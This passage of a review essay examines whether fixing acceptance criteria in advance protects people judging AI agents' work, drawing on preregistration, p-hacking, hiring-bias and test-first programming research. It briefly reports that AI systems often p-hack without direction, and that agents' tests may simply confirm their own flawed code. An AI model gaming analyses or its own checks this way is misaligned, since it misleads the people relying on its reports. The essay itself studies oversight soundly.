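One explanation is that participants had learned to recognise such studies. Those who had taken part in a similar one were more inclined to favour the woman, perhaps to avoid looking sexist. Those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs also favoured her. If attitudes and awareness changed between 2005 and 2020, the early results may have been accurate at the time. They may also have been flukes of small samples, and the replication can't show which explanation is right.

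Tierney and colleagues do not describe a condition in the hiring study in which people committed to criteria in advance. The study therefore neither confirms nor refutes Uhlmann and Cohen's third experiment, but the bias that commitment was supposed to remove did not appear in the larger sample. The result for people who felt objective fits the idea that people shift their criteria to suit whichever candidate they favour. But it comes from a subgroup in a study with many measures, and the effect on criteria was absent in the sample as a whole.

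### Committing to a method before seeing its result

The same paper does report a retest of commitment in a different setting, using data from the last study in Ebersole's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*. Parents and people who expected to become parents judged scientific studies of whether young children do better in day care or at home. The studies used either random assignment or statistical matching, which compares children who are alike in other respects. Before learning any results, some participants had to say which method they considered more valid.

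Participants who had made no such commitment rejected the methods of studies that contradicted their beliefs and accepted the methods of studies that agreed with them. Among those who had committed, prior beliefs no longer predicted how they evaluated the evidence, and they changed their beliefs more in response to it. This is close to the principal's situation, with the worth of a method as the standard and the side the result supports as the irrelevant feature.

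Here, though, belief influenced the standard, whereas goal shifting as defined above starts from a preference. Tierney and colleagues could separate the two because some participants thought home care was better for children but used day care or planned to. An earlier, smaller experiment had found that such people favoured whichever method made day care look harmless. In the new data, they favoured whichever method fitted their belief, and actual parents were no more biased than prospective ones. Since wishes had no visible effect, there was no such effect for commitment to remove. The team also planned this comparison after Ebersole had collected the data, although his own predictions about commitment were preregistered.

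Tierney and colleagues add that it can be rational to judge evidence in light of prior beliefs. A principal who has read 40 complaints and found none about billing is right to be suspicious of a report that puts billing first. That suspicion is a reason to inspect the report's labels, but hardly a reason to decide that comparing labels was never a good test. Committing to the test in advance makes it harder to reject it afterwards.

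### Thirty ways to make selection fairer

A much larger study compared criteria with other remedies for biased selection. For *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to submit short interventions and tested 30 of them on more than 20,000 people over four rounds.

Participants chose members for an imaginary academic honour society from 64 applications and were told to accept about half. Each application showed two grade averages, an interview score, a rating of the recommendation letters and a photograph. On a common scale, the four qualifications added up to 14 for the stronger half and 13 for the weaker half, so every decision had a correct answer.

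The researchers separated two kinds of failure, low sensitivity and a biased threshold. Sensitivity is how well a person tells strong applicants from weak ones. The threshold is how strong an applicant has to seem before the person accepts them, so a lower threshold for attractive applicants is a bias in their favour. In the second round, people who received no intervention had an average sensitivity of 1.02, and their threshold was on average 0.12 lower for attractive applicants. Under the standard model, a person with those averages would accept about 34 per cent of weak applicants who are attractive and 30 per cent of those who are not.

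Eight of the entries involved evaluation criteria. Three supplied participants with criteria or a rule, and five had participants form their own, which is nearer to what a principal does. Six of the eight did well enough in the first round to enter the second:

| Second round of the contest | Source of the criteria | Correct decisions | Sensitivity | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | none | 67.8% | 1.02 | 0.12 |
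| Two-Out-of-Three Rule | supplied | 80.3% | 1.87 | 0.02 |
| Criteria Reinforcement Exercise | supplied | 73.7% | 1.62 | 0.01 |
| Propositional-Statistical Learning | supplied | 64.5% | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Criteria from Mean Values | participant | 67.4% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| Single-Criterion Exercise | participant | 65.0% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Criteria from Min-Max Values | participant | 66.7% | 0.96 | 0.10 |

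Two of the supplied sets of criteria nearly closed the gap and also made people much better at the task. Criteria that people made themselves helped less. One version cut the gap by two thirds but barely changed accuracy, another halved the gap but made decisions slightly worse, and a third barely changed the gap. People can evidently commit to a poor rule and still apply it fairly. Even a good set of criteria had a drawback, because people who did the Criteria Reinforcement Exercise accepted only 39 per cent of applicants when the instructions called for about half.

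Appeals to fairness were even less effective. Telling participants that they would have to justify one of their decisions afterwards had no detectable effect. Seven interventions warned people about bias or gave general advice on overcoming it, and none had an effect that lasted into the second round. One of these suggested covering irrelevant information with a hand, as orchestras use screens at auditions. The gap was exactly the same as with no intervention, although the researchers did not check whether people followed the instructions.

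Roy and colleagues conclude that the most effective interventions mostly gave people concrete strategies that directed attention to relevant criteria. The four best also worked when the irrelevant information was political affiliation, and among people who said they had hiring experience.

This is good evidence for having definite criteria, but weaker evidence for fixing them early. No two conditions used the same criteria with and without advance commitment, so the benefit may come from knowing a good rule. The threshold measure is also ambiguous, because someone who lowers the standard for attractive applicants would produce the same pattern of decisions as someone who keeps the same standard but sees those applicants' qualifications as slightly better.

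### Judging an AI system's answers

Most evidence on people overseeing AI concerns whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people knew that a model was usually but not always right. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave their own answer and a probability, talked to the model for as long as they liked, and then answered again. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers gave it the questions alone.

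Participants were right 55 per cent of the time on their own and 71 per cent after talking to the model. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had copied its original answers. The average probability they gave the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81. The odds they gave it rose by a factor of about four and a half when it was right, and still roughly doubled when it was wrong.

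Reading arguments for both sides made people more cautious about the model's answer, and more accurate when that answer was wrong. The second finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and the accuracy gain across all questions was too small to distinguish from chance.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had more time and better resources to work through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a probability, read GPT-4's answer, recorded another probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and recorded a final one. One group also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. That group ended with 73 per cent correct and the other with 74 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for the model's answers. On average, research made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

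Everyone in both experiments committed to an answer before seeing the model's. Recchia and colleagues cannot say whether this step helped, because no group skipped it, but they do show that recording an answer doesn't stop people from being drawn to a wrong one from the model. Other experiments have compared people with and without such a step. In a review of earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues report that making users engage with a task before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance but takes more effort. The two findings are compatible, since people can rely on a model less than they otherwise would and still rely on it too much.

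### Why an answer is not a criterion

Criteria written in advance let the principal check the agent's work whichever answer it gives. Recording an answer in advance is similar, but it only preserves what the principal thought. If the agent disagrees, the principal knows that at least one of them is wrong but has no rule for finding out who.

The better the principal is at a task, the more likely it is that the model is wrong when they disagree. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the principal is right 55 per cent of the time, the model is right 75 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model is right in 71 per cent of cases, so the principal should usually defer to it. If the principal were right 90 per cent of the time, the model would be right in only 25 per cent of their disagreements. The participants in the first oversight experiment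 were close to guessing on their own, so their first answers gave them little reason to doubt the model.

Recording an answer may also create a preference for it. A principal who has written down "late deliveries" as the most common complaint may start to hope that the report agrees, and let that hope affect the grade. However, Ebersole found that recording a prediction can make people more ready to learn. In several of his studies, people predicted their score on a hard anagram task either before or after doing it. Those who predicted beforehand were less accurate, and they revised their opinion of their own verbal ability more. But they were predicting their own performance, and had no agent's work to approve or reject.

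Answering first also requires the principal to do, or at least attempt, the work they wanted to avoid by delegating. For a long report or a program, there may be no single answer to write down.

The complaints example combines the two forms of commitment with a manageable amount of work. The principal first records 40 labels by hand, few enough to do carefully. Those labels make it possible to count mismatches in the AI's work, and the rule "at least 36" settles in advance how many are too many. Without the rule, a principal who found seven mismatches would have to decide on the spot whether seven is a lot.

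### How well the second premise holds here

The argument's second premise was that setting criteria before seeing the work reduces the distortion that comes from seeing it. Part of this is necessarily true, because a threshold recorded before the report arrives cannot depend on the report. It is an open question whether people then stick to the threshold or find a way around it that feels legitimate.

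Ebersole's study is the best evidence that people stick to criteria they set in advance, but it concerns beliefs about child care research. The hiring experiment that tested whether committing to criteria prevents favouritism was small, and the favouritism has since proved hard to reproduce. Nobody appears to have tested this on delegated AI work by having principals judge outputs that differ only in whether the conclusion is welcome, with half of the principals setting their criteria first. On this evidence, setting criteria first probably does reduce goal shifting, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

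As with outcome bias, a precise criterion probably protects better than a vague one. A principal who wrote "at least 36 of 40" can still accept 33, but only by knowingly overriding that figure.

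## What preregistration shows about fixing standards in advance

Even "at least 36 of 40" leaves the principal some discretion. Suppose the principal counts 33 matches, rereads the seven complaints on which the labels differ, and decides that four of them are too ambiguous to count. The agent now has 33 matches out of 36, or 92 per cent, which is above the original threshold of 90 per cent. Each exclusion may be defensible, but the principal never checked the 33 matches for ambiguous complaints, and probably would not have reread anything if the count had been 37.

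Scientists have the same freedom when they analyse data. Preregistration is meant to limit that freedom, and several research teams have measured whether it does. Their evidence comes from medicine, psychology and economics, not from people judging an agent's work.

### How free choice produces false positives

A researcher testing whether a drug lowers blood pressure must decide which patients to exclude, how long after treatment to measure, and whether to adjust for age. Each question has several reasonable answers. If the drug does nothing, a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level will still show an effect (a false positive) 5 per cent of the time.

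If the researcher runs five independent tests, the chance that all of them correctly find nothing is 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 23 per cent. That chance rises to 40 per cent with ten tests and 64 per cent with twenty. Different analyses of the same data tend to give similar results, so the real chance of a false positive is usually lower than these figures.

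Choosing the analysis that gives a significant result is called p-hacking. HARKing ("hypothesizing after results are known") is a related practice, which *Reproducibility* (2025) links to hindsight bias. Neither requires dishonesty. A researcher who runs only one analysis still has the problem if different data would have led them to choose another.

A higher rate of false positives makes every positive result less believable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true and that studies detect a true effect 80 per cent of the time. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the studies produce 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64 per cent of positive results are correct. At a rate of 20 per cent, they produce 180 false positives, and only 31 per cent of positive results are correct. *The Certainty Bound* (2026), a mathematical paper, gives the same 31 per cent figure for a search across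 analyses that raises the false positive rate to 20 per cent. It also shows that fixing a single analysis in advance brings the rate back to 5 per cent, provided that researchers comply. If the plan lists several analyses, or researchers follow it only in part, the rate stays above 5 per cent.

### Applying this to delegated work

In delegated work, the acceptance criterion corresponds to the hypothesis, the output to the data, and the principal to the analyst. A false positive corresponds to accepting a poor report because it passes one of several standards the principal could have chosen.

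The comparison fails in some respects. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure doesn't depend on what the researcher hopes, but a principal's aims can legitimately change. If the discovery about the software update makes the principal want a report on updates instead, accepting the report for that purpose is not a false positive. Also, the 5 per cent level describes a rate over many tests, while a principal usually has one report and needs to know whether it is good enough. The principal can often check it further, for example by labelling another 40 complaints.

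Outputs also take much less time and effort to produce than most scientific data, so a principal whose agent fails the test can run the agent again. Suppose an agent labels each complaint correctly with a probability of 80 per cent, and its errors are independent from run to run. It has about an 8 per cent chance of matching at least 36 of 40 labels. If the principal runs it five times and keeps the best result, the chance rises to about 33 per cent, even though the written criterion hasn't changed.

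Researchers who use language models as instruments face a version of this problem. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) notes that preregistration protects a study only if the data do not yet exist when the researcher commits. Anyone can query an existing model first and register afterwards, so the paper proposes registering studies for the next model. It also cites evidence that AI systems often p-hack without human direction. A principal who delegates a statistical analysis may therefore need to specify the method in advance as well as the criteria, or at least require a list of every analysis the agent ran.

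### Heart trials before and after registration

ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register of clinical trials, opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8 per cent) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

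Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Suppose those twelve do not include the two successes, and researchers had been free to present the other measure as each trial's main outcome. Then 14 of the 25 trials, or 56 per cent, would have counted as successes, almost the same share as before 2000.

This is a before-and-after comparison, however, so other changes may have contributed to the decline. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift away from placebos, which 60 per cent of the earlier trials and 64 per cent of the later ones used. Industry funding did not explain the decline either. But the drugs under test may have become less promising, or ordinary care may have improved enough that the drugs added less benefit. Eighteen of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before the register opened, so they must have registered after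 they were under way.

Other evidence from medicine is mixed. A later review by economists cites two studies. One found that registration requirements reduced bias in favour of drug trials' sponsors. The other found no change in the distribution of results near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration.

### Registered Reports and ordinary preregistration

A Registered Report goes further than a preregistration because a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the researchers collect any data. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked whether results supported the first hypothesis in 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. They did in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

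That gap is large, but early commitment may explain only part of it. Journals using this format accept papers before seeing the results, so they cannot favour positive findings. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.

Ordinary preregistration, without the journal's promise, shows much less effect. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. They found no association between preregistration and either the share of significant results or the size of effects. The preregistered studies did have larger samples, averaging about 960 participants against 537. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) interprets the early evidence more favourably, as a sign that preregistration leads to smaller effects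 and more null results. The matched comparison suggests that these benefits depend on what researchers commit to and on whether the journal also makes a commitment.

The journal's promise may matter because reviewers can penalize a search that finds nothing, as the audit seniors did when they marked Sam down. A principal could similarly promise to accept any security review that meets the written criteria, even if it finds no flaws.

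### Registration without a detailed plan

In economics, researchers can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this to study registration and planning separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. For 83 of the articles, researchers had registered the trial before it ended, and for 44 of those 83 they had also attached an analysis plan.

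The team looked for a surplus of results that only just reached significance, which would suggest p-hacking or a preference among journals for significant results. Registration alone made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, however, the share of results near the 5 per cent threshold that fell on the significant side was about 10 percentage points lower when there was a plan. The team also estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one:

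| Economics trials | Articles | Relative chance of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 231 | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 83 | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 39 | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 44 | 1.38 |

These results support detailed plans less strongly than they first appear to. Trials with a plan had fewer barely significant results than registered trials without one, but not significantly fewer than unregistered trials. The difference also disappeared at the 10 per cent threshold. Researchers chose whether to write a plan, and more careful researchers may have been more likely to write one. Brodeur and colleagues had not preregistered this part of their analysis. They also warn that plans might work less well if journals made them compulsory.

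The registrations were often incomplete or vague. About a third of the results in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration did not mention. Some registrations named only "health outcomes" rather than a precise outcome such as the incidence of cardiac arrest. Vague wording makes it easier to claim that a result was planned. When the registration was vague, 74 per cent of results matched a registered outcome, compared with 68 per cent when it was specific. But the team found no clear evidence that specific registrations reduced p-hacking, so the case for precise wording rests partly on logic.

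### Departures that nobody mentions

A plan can constrain an analysis only if researchers follow it, and many do not. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined early papers with a preregistration badge in the journal *Psychological Science*. Of 38 plans, 11 were too hard to find or not detailed enough to check. The other 27 covered one study each. Researchers followed the plan fully in two of these studies, disclosed every departure in one, and did not fully disclose at least one departure in the remaining 24.

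Most undisclosed departures concerned the statistical analysis (13 studies) and the rules for excluding data (12 studies). The principal who dropped four ambiguous complaints was also deciding which data to exclude. But a departure is not necessarily a sign of bias. In one study, the researchers planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake, and said so. Counting departures doesn't show how often they change a study's conclusion.

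Larger samples show the same pattern. *Selective hypothesis reporting in psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles and found that 52 per cent of studies omitted a planned hypothesis, 57 per cent added one, and 18 per cent changed the direction of one. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, an earlier project called COMPare checked 67 trials in five top medical journals. The trial reports left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 others without disclosing them, an average of more than five of each per trial. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only four papers, 28 per cent of those checked, followed the plan or disclosed every departure.

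Careful record-keeping doesn't prevent this entirely. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports a study registered to cover 23 versions of language models from six families. The researchers lacked the computing power for all of them, so they collected data on only 12 versions from three families, but didn't record the reduction as a departure at the time. They discovered it after the main analysis, and only because they could compare the registered list with the one they had used. They disclosed it in their thirteenth amendment and recalculated the study's chance of detecting an effect.

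A public plan also lets outsiders make this comparison. *It's Ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, discusses a paper whose abstract called the study "pre-registered" although the reported evidence did not come from the registered analysis. Readers could see the mismatch because both documents were available. But few reviewers seem to make the comparison. *The Uptake of Preregistration*, a study of sports science, cites a check of 201 preregistered articles in which 18 per cent of reviewers or editors mentioned the preregistration, and 10 per cent discussed how it related to the paper.

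### Experiments on making plans work

Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested whether showing reviewers the plan helps, in a randomised trial at 13 medical journals. The journals switched at different times from their usual practice to giving reviewers a sheet with the registered main outcome of the trial under review. Among accepted papers, the published main outcome matched a clearly registered one in 40 of 105 (38 per cent) before the change and 27 of 68 (40 per cent) after it. After statistical adjustment, the estimated rate of matching was 6 percentage points lower with the sheet, with a 90 per cent interval from 27 points lower to 15 points higher. A moderate benefit is still possible, but showing reviewers the registered outcome did not solve the problem, since most papers accepted after the change still lacked such a match.

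*Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023) reports another experiment, in which 120 research teams received the same questions and data. Of these, 61 preregistered their analysis and 59 planned it on an altered version of the data, which showed them what they would have to handle but not the real answer. The teams that used altered data departed from their plans less often and in fewer respects than the teams that preregistered. The two methods took about the same time.

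A principal could imitate this by asking someone to hide a report's conclusions while the principal sets the detailed marking rules. In the complaints example, a colleague could show the principal which complaints have unclear wording without revealing how the agent labelled them. The principal could then exclude those complaints without knowing whether that would raise or lower the agent's score.

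Neither experiment compared preregistering with not preregistering. Ebersole's study of child care research did compare commitment with no commitment, but it measured how people judged methods, not how they analysed their own data.

### What the sceptics object to

Some critics object that preregistration cannot repair a weak theory, even when researchers follow the plan. If a theory predicts only that two groups will differ somehow, a preregistered difference hardly supports it, because many rival theories predict the same thing. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* similarly argues that the validity of a statistical analysis does not depend on whether it was preregistered. Strictly following a bad plan can even prevent researchers from correcting it.

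Defenders of preregistration can accept all of this and still value a plan as evidence of how hard a test was to pass. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, which would probably have exposed an error if one existed. A prediction that an effect will fall within a narrow range is easier to refute than a prediction that there will be some effect, so it earns more support if it succeeds. The plan shows readers which prediction the researcher made. Likewise, a principal's note of "at least 36" shows that the report had a real chance of failing, but it doesn't show that 36 was the right number.

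This reply assumes that researchers wrote the plan without knowing what would pass. In *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Maziarz describes "pre-hacking", in which researchers try out analyses and then register one that works, and argues that even an ideal plan would not prevent it. A principal does much the same by running the agent privately, seeing 33 matches, writing "at least 32" as the criterion and running the agent again. The date on the note would be genuine, but it would not reveal the trial run.

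*Breaking free* objects that registration has become a quick signal of credibility that reviewers use instead of checking the work. The low rate at which reviewers mention plans fits that complaint. But the objection is to trusting the label, and it doesn't apply to readers who compare the plan with the paper.

Preregistration may also be useful for reasons unrelated to p-hacking. *Why I like preregistration and it's not about p-hacking* (2025) recommends imagining what the world might be like, simulating data from it, and trying the analysis on those data. A principal can test acceptance criteria the same way, using a mock report. If a report with eight deliberate labelling errors among the 40 complaints would pass, the criteria need work before the agent starts.

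### Vagueness, enforcement and disclosure

The plans failed most often on exclusions and methods of analysis, which researchers either left open or specified and then ignored. For the complaints test, the principal should therefore set the threshold and also decide whether a complaint with two causes matches if the agent names either one, which complaints are too unclear to use, whether removing one lowers the required number of matches, and how many times the agent may try.

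Longer forms might help people remember such questions. In *The Potential of Preregistration in Psychology*, van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 studies and found that more comprehensive templates usually produced plans that another researcher could follow more easily. But people who choose a long form may be more careful anyway. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised one comparison of templates because most of the plans on one side came from a group already selected for being informative.

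Enforcing criteria takes more than a second reader. In the journal trial, reviewers were shown the registered outcome, yet the mismatch between registered and reported outcomes persisted. A colleague who receives the criteria with the report may do no better, unless they must mark each criterion as met or failed and can stop the principal from accepting the work. Registered Reports bind the journal in a comparable way and show the largest difference in results, though no experiment has isolated the journal's promise as the cause.

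To disclose any changes, the principal can list the original criteria beside the verdict and give a result for each, including any dropped or changed. "33 of 40 matched; 36 required; accepted because the update needs urgent attention" is an honest record of an override. "92 per cent matched" is accurate after the four exclusions, but it hides the original failure and the decision that turned it into a pass.

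## Writing tests before the code, and judging AI-written code by them

In programming, a computer can count how many cases pass, and nobody can leave out awkward cases without editing the test. Some programmers write each test before the code it checks, a practice called test-first programming or test-driven development. This is the closest ordinary programming comes to setting acceptance criteria in advance, and several research teams have compared it with writing the tests afterwards.

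### The test-first cycle

Suppose a programmer needs a function that counts how often each cause appears in a list of complaint labels. The first step is to write a test, such as this one in Python:

```
assert count_causes(["late", "billing", "late"]) == {"late": 2, "billing": 1}
```

For this list, the function has to return two late deliveries and one billing complaint. The programmer runs the test, and it fails because the function does not exist yet. This failure is useful because a test that passes before there is any code can't be checking much. The programmer then writes just enough code to make the test pass. Finally, the programmer tidies the code, for example by removing duplication, and runs all the tests again in case the tidying broke something. The cycle then repeats with a new test.

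The next test might contain both "Late" and "late", so the programmer has to decide whether they are the same cause. If the programmer writes the code first, they may settle that question by accident and later write a test to match whatever the code does.

The test above is a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program. An acceptance test checks whether the program does what the person who asked for it wanted, for example, whether it reads a file of 400 complaints and lists the five most common causes. A program can pass all its unit tests and still fail the acceptance test if the programmer misunderstood the request. People who delegate a whole program therefore mainly need acceptance tests.

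### Does the order matter, or only having tests?

Test-first programmers also tend to work in short steps, so any benefit could come from the short steps rather than from writing the tests first. Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues (2016) tried to separate the two effects in *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process*. They observed 39 professionals at two companies during five-day workshops that taught both test-first and test-last programming. Software logged each edit and test run, and divided the work into cycles that ended when all the tests passed. For each of 82 pieces of work, the researchers measured the typical cycle length, how much it varied, how often the test came first, and how much of the work was tidying up code. They scored the quality of the code with their own acceptance tests.

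Short, steady cycles were associated with better code. In the final statistical model, a typical cycle of 8 minutes rather than about 50 was associated with quality scores up to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale. How often participants wrote the test first predicted quality so weakly that the team's selection procedure dropped it from the model. More tidying was associated with lower quality, perhaps because participants added untested features as they tidied.

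Nobody assigned participants to short or long cycles, however, so better programmers may simply have worked in shorter ones. The model accounted for only about 12 per cent of the variation in quality. On average, participants wrote the test first in a third of their cycles, so the study provides little evidence about people who do it nearly every time.

Santos, Vegas and colleagues (2020) studied the order of testing and coding more directly in *A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development*. They ran 12 experiments with 411 students and professionals at eight universities and four companies. In one condition participants wrote tests first, and in the other they worked in similarly small steps but wrote each test after the code. The researchers scored each finished program by the percentage it passed of their own tests, which were hidden from participants.

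Test-first programs scored about 7 points lower, with a 95 per cent interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.4 higher, so a large benefit for beginners looks unlikely. The results varied a lot between sites. At one university the test-first programs scored 29 points lower, while at a company with only eight participants they scored 17 points higher. Everyone was new to both methods and had two and a half hours per task, so experienced test-first programmers might do better.

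### The teams at IBM and Microsoft

Studies of working teams are much more favourable to test-first programming. In *Realizing quality improvement through test driven development*, Nagappan, Maximilien and colleagues (2008) examined three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had adopted it. Before release, their products had 40 to 90 per cent fewer defects per thousand lines of code than similar projects that had not. Managers estimated that initial development had taken 15 to 35 per cent longer, according to InfoQ's news report on the study, *TDD Improves Quality* (2009). The teams agreed that lower maintenance costs made up for this.

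But the comparison projects had different people building different software. Santos and colleagues also looked at 36 earlier studies, whose results ranged from 39 per cent worse with test-first programming to 267 per cent better. Most of these studies compared it with waterfall development, in which programmers write the whole system before testing it. A team that switches from waterfall to test-first programming not only writes tests before code but also tests earlier and works in much shorter steps. Industrial teams also had months or years to practise, while most of the experiments lasted days. The gains at IBM and Microsoft may well be real, but they are weak evidence about the effect of writing tests first.

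### Why code quality doesn't settle the question

Even if the order had no effect at all on the quality of code, it could still protect a principal's verdict. The experiments measured how well people programmed, and nobody in them had to accept or reject a program. The researchers also scored both groups with the same acceptance tests. No programmer could move that standard, so the experiments could not have detected an effect of order on where people set it. (There was still a little room for discretion. When a program failed because of a trivial error, Santos and colleagues corrected the error.)

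To find out whether writing tests first leads to a more accurate verdict, researchers would have to keep the program the same and vary when principals write their tests. Suppose an agent's program counts "Late" and "late" as two causes, but the principal needs them counted as one. Some principals would write their tests from the request alone, and others after trying the program. If the second group more often wrote tests that the faulty program passed, the order would matter to the verdict, whether or not it also affected programming.

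In ordinary projects, writing a test first can also reveal that a requirement is missing or wrong. Fucci and colleagues mention this benefit, but their study could not detect it because participants knew all the requirements from the start and the requirements never changed. A principal who has to choose an expected result for "Late" and "late" may notice that the request was ambiguous.

### TiCoder: approving tests before seeing the code

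TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft, uses tests to find such ambiguities. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*:

1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. A language model writes many candidate programs and many candidate tests, each with an input and an expected result.
3. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs and picks a test on which the programs disagree.
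4. The user answers that the expected result is right, wrong or undefined, which means that the function should never receive that input.
5. TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer. It then asks about another test or shows the remaining programs, along with the tests the user approved.

In one example, the user wants a function that recognises "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the function should accept "aa_bb_cc". If the user meant exactly two sequences and answers no, TiCoder discards every program that accepts that string.

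To choose a test, TiCoder counts how many programs pass it and how many fail it, then divides the smaller number by the larger. With ten programs, a five-five split scores 1, and either answer from the user eliminates half of them. A nine-one split scores 0.11. If all ten programs agree, the score is 0. TiCoder is therefore good at finding ambiguities that the model resolved in different ways, but if every program contains the same misreading, a test that would expose it scores 0.

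A useless test can also score highly. For one function that could not handle an empty list, the top-ranked test used an empty list. Of 80 programs, 8 passed it, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The correct answer was "undefined", so the test eliminated none of the programs.

### The experiment with 15 programmers

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. The study lists six from industry and nine from academia, although Lahiri, a member of the team, later called them professional developers.

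Each participant did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with bugs that GPT-3.5 had produced. Participants had to say whether the assistant had offered a correct program and, if so, which one. The first assistant showed all five programs straight away. The second asked participants to approve or reject the expected results of two tests, then removed the programs that conflicted with their answers. The third gave only the test inputs, and participants had to supply the expected results.

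| What the assistant did first | Correct judgments | Mental load (0–100) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45.5 | 328 seconds |
| Asked users to approve or reject results | 84% | 28.0 | 284 seconds |
| Asked users to supply results | 64% | 29.5 | 254 seconds |

People judged correctly about twice as often when they approved or rejected results (p = 0.001). When they supplied the results, the improvement was smaller and not statistically significant. Participants reported significantly less mental load with both versions of TiCoder, but the differences in time could easily be due to chance.

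One task shows why supplying a result was harder. The function had to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result approved it, but half of those who had to supply the result wrote 3. It may be easier to recognise a correct criterion than to write one. But Fakhoury and colleagues point out that some participants might also have approved 3 if the AI had proposed it. After such a mistake, TiCoder discards every correct program.

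### What TiCoder's users committed to

TiCoder's users fixed their criteria in advance, in the sense that they approved the tests before seeing any code. But the AI drafted the tests, and TiCoder used the candidate programs to choose which ones to ask about. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people judge AI-written code by criteria they write unaided. The third assistant came closest to testing this, but the AI still chose the inputs.

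The experiment also can't show how much of the improvement came from receiving the tests before reading the programs, because no group received the same tests afterwards. TiCoder usually left participants with three or four programs to choose from instead of five, which raises the chance of guessing the correct one from 20 per cent to between 25 and 33 per cent. That is too small to explain the jump from 40 to 84 per cent, but it probably helped. The approved tests also gave participants concrete examples to use when reading the code.

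In a separate simulation, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a program that always answered correctly. On one set of programming problems, GPT-4's first attempt was correct 67 per cent of the time. After one TiCoder question, its top-ranked program was correct 82 per cent of the time. Putting all the available tests in the prompt instead gave 81 per cent. So one question helped about as much as the full set of tests, at least with GPT-4 and a user who never makes mistakes.

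### How developers use tests with AI in 2026

Developers seldom write tests before prompting, so their tests usually come from the same AI as the code. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests are not independent evidence. The user then has to check that the tests are correct, as well as the code.

Suppose an agent misreads 20 requests out of 100. If it writes its tests from the same misreadings, all 20 wrong programs pass. If someone else writes thorough tests and independently makes the same misreadings at the same rate, only about 4 wrong programs pass. A second copy of the same model would probably share more than 4 of the misreadings. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls the problem circular validation, and cites a finding that 10 per cent of practitioners hand quality checks back to the AI that wrote the code.

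Data from shared software projects show how often agents write tests, but not whether they write them before the code or afterwards to match it. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), 42.9 per cent of proposed changes made with an agent's help include tests, compared with 40.0 per cent of those by people alone. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that AI had written 16.4 per cent of the changes that added tests.

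*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) reports that five of the developers observed at work tested more systematically when they used agents. One had the agent generate tests for every change, to reinforce test-first programming. However, many developers don't always check AI-written code. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 *State of Code* report and found that 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48 per cent always verified it before adding it to a project.

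### From tests to written specifications

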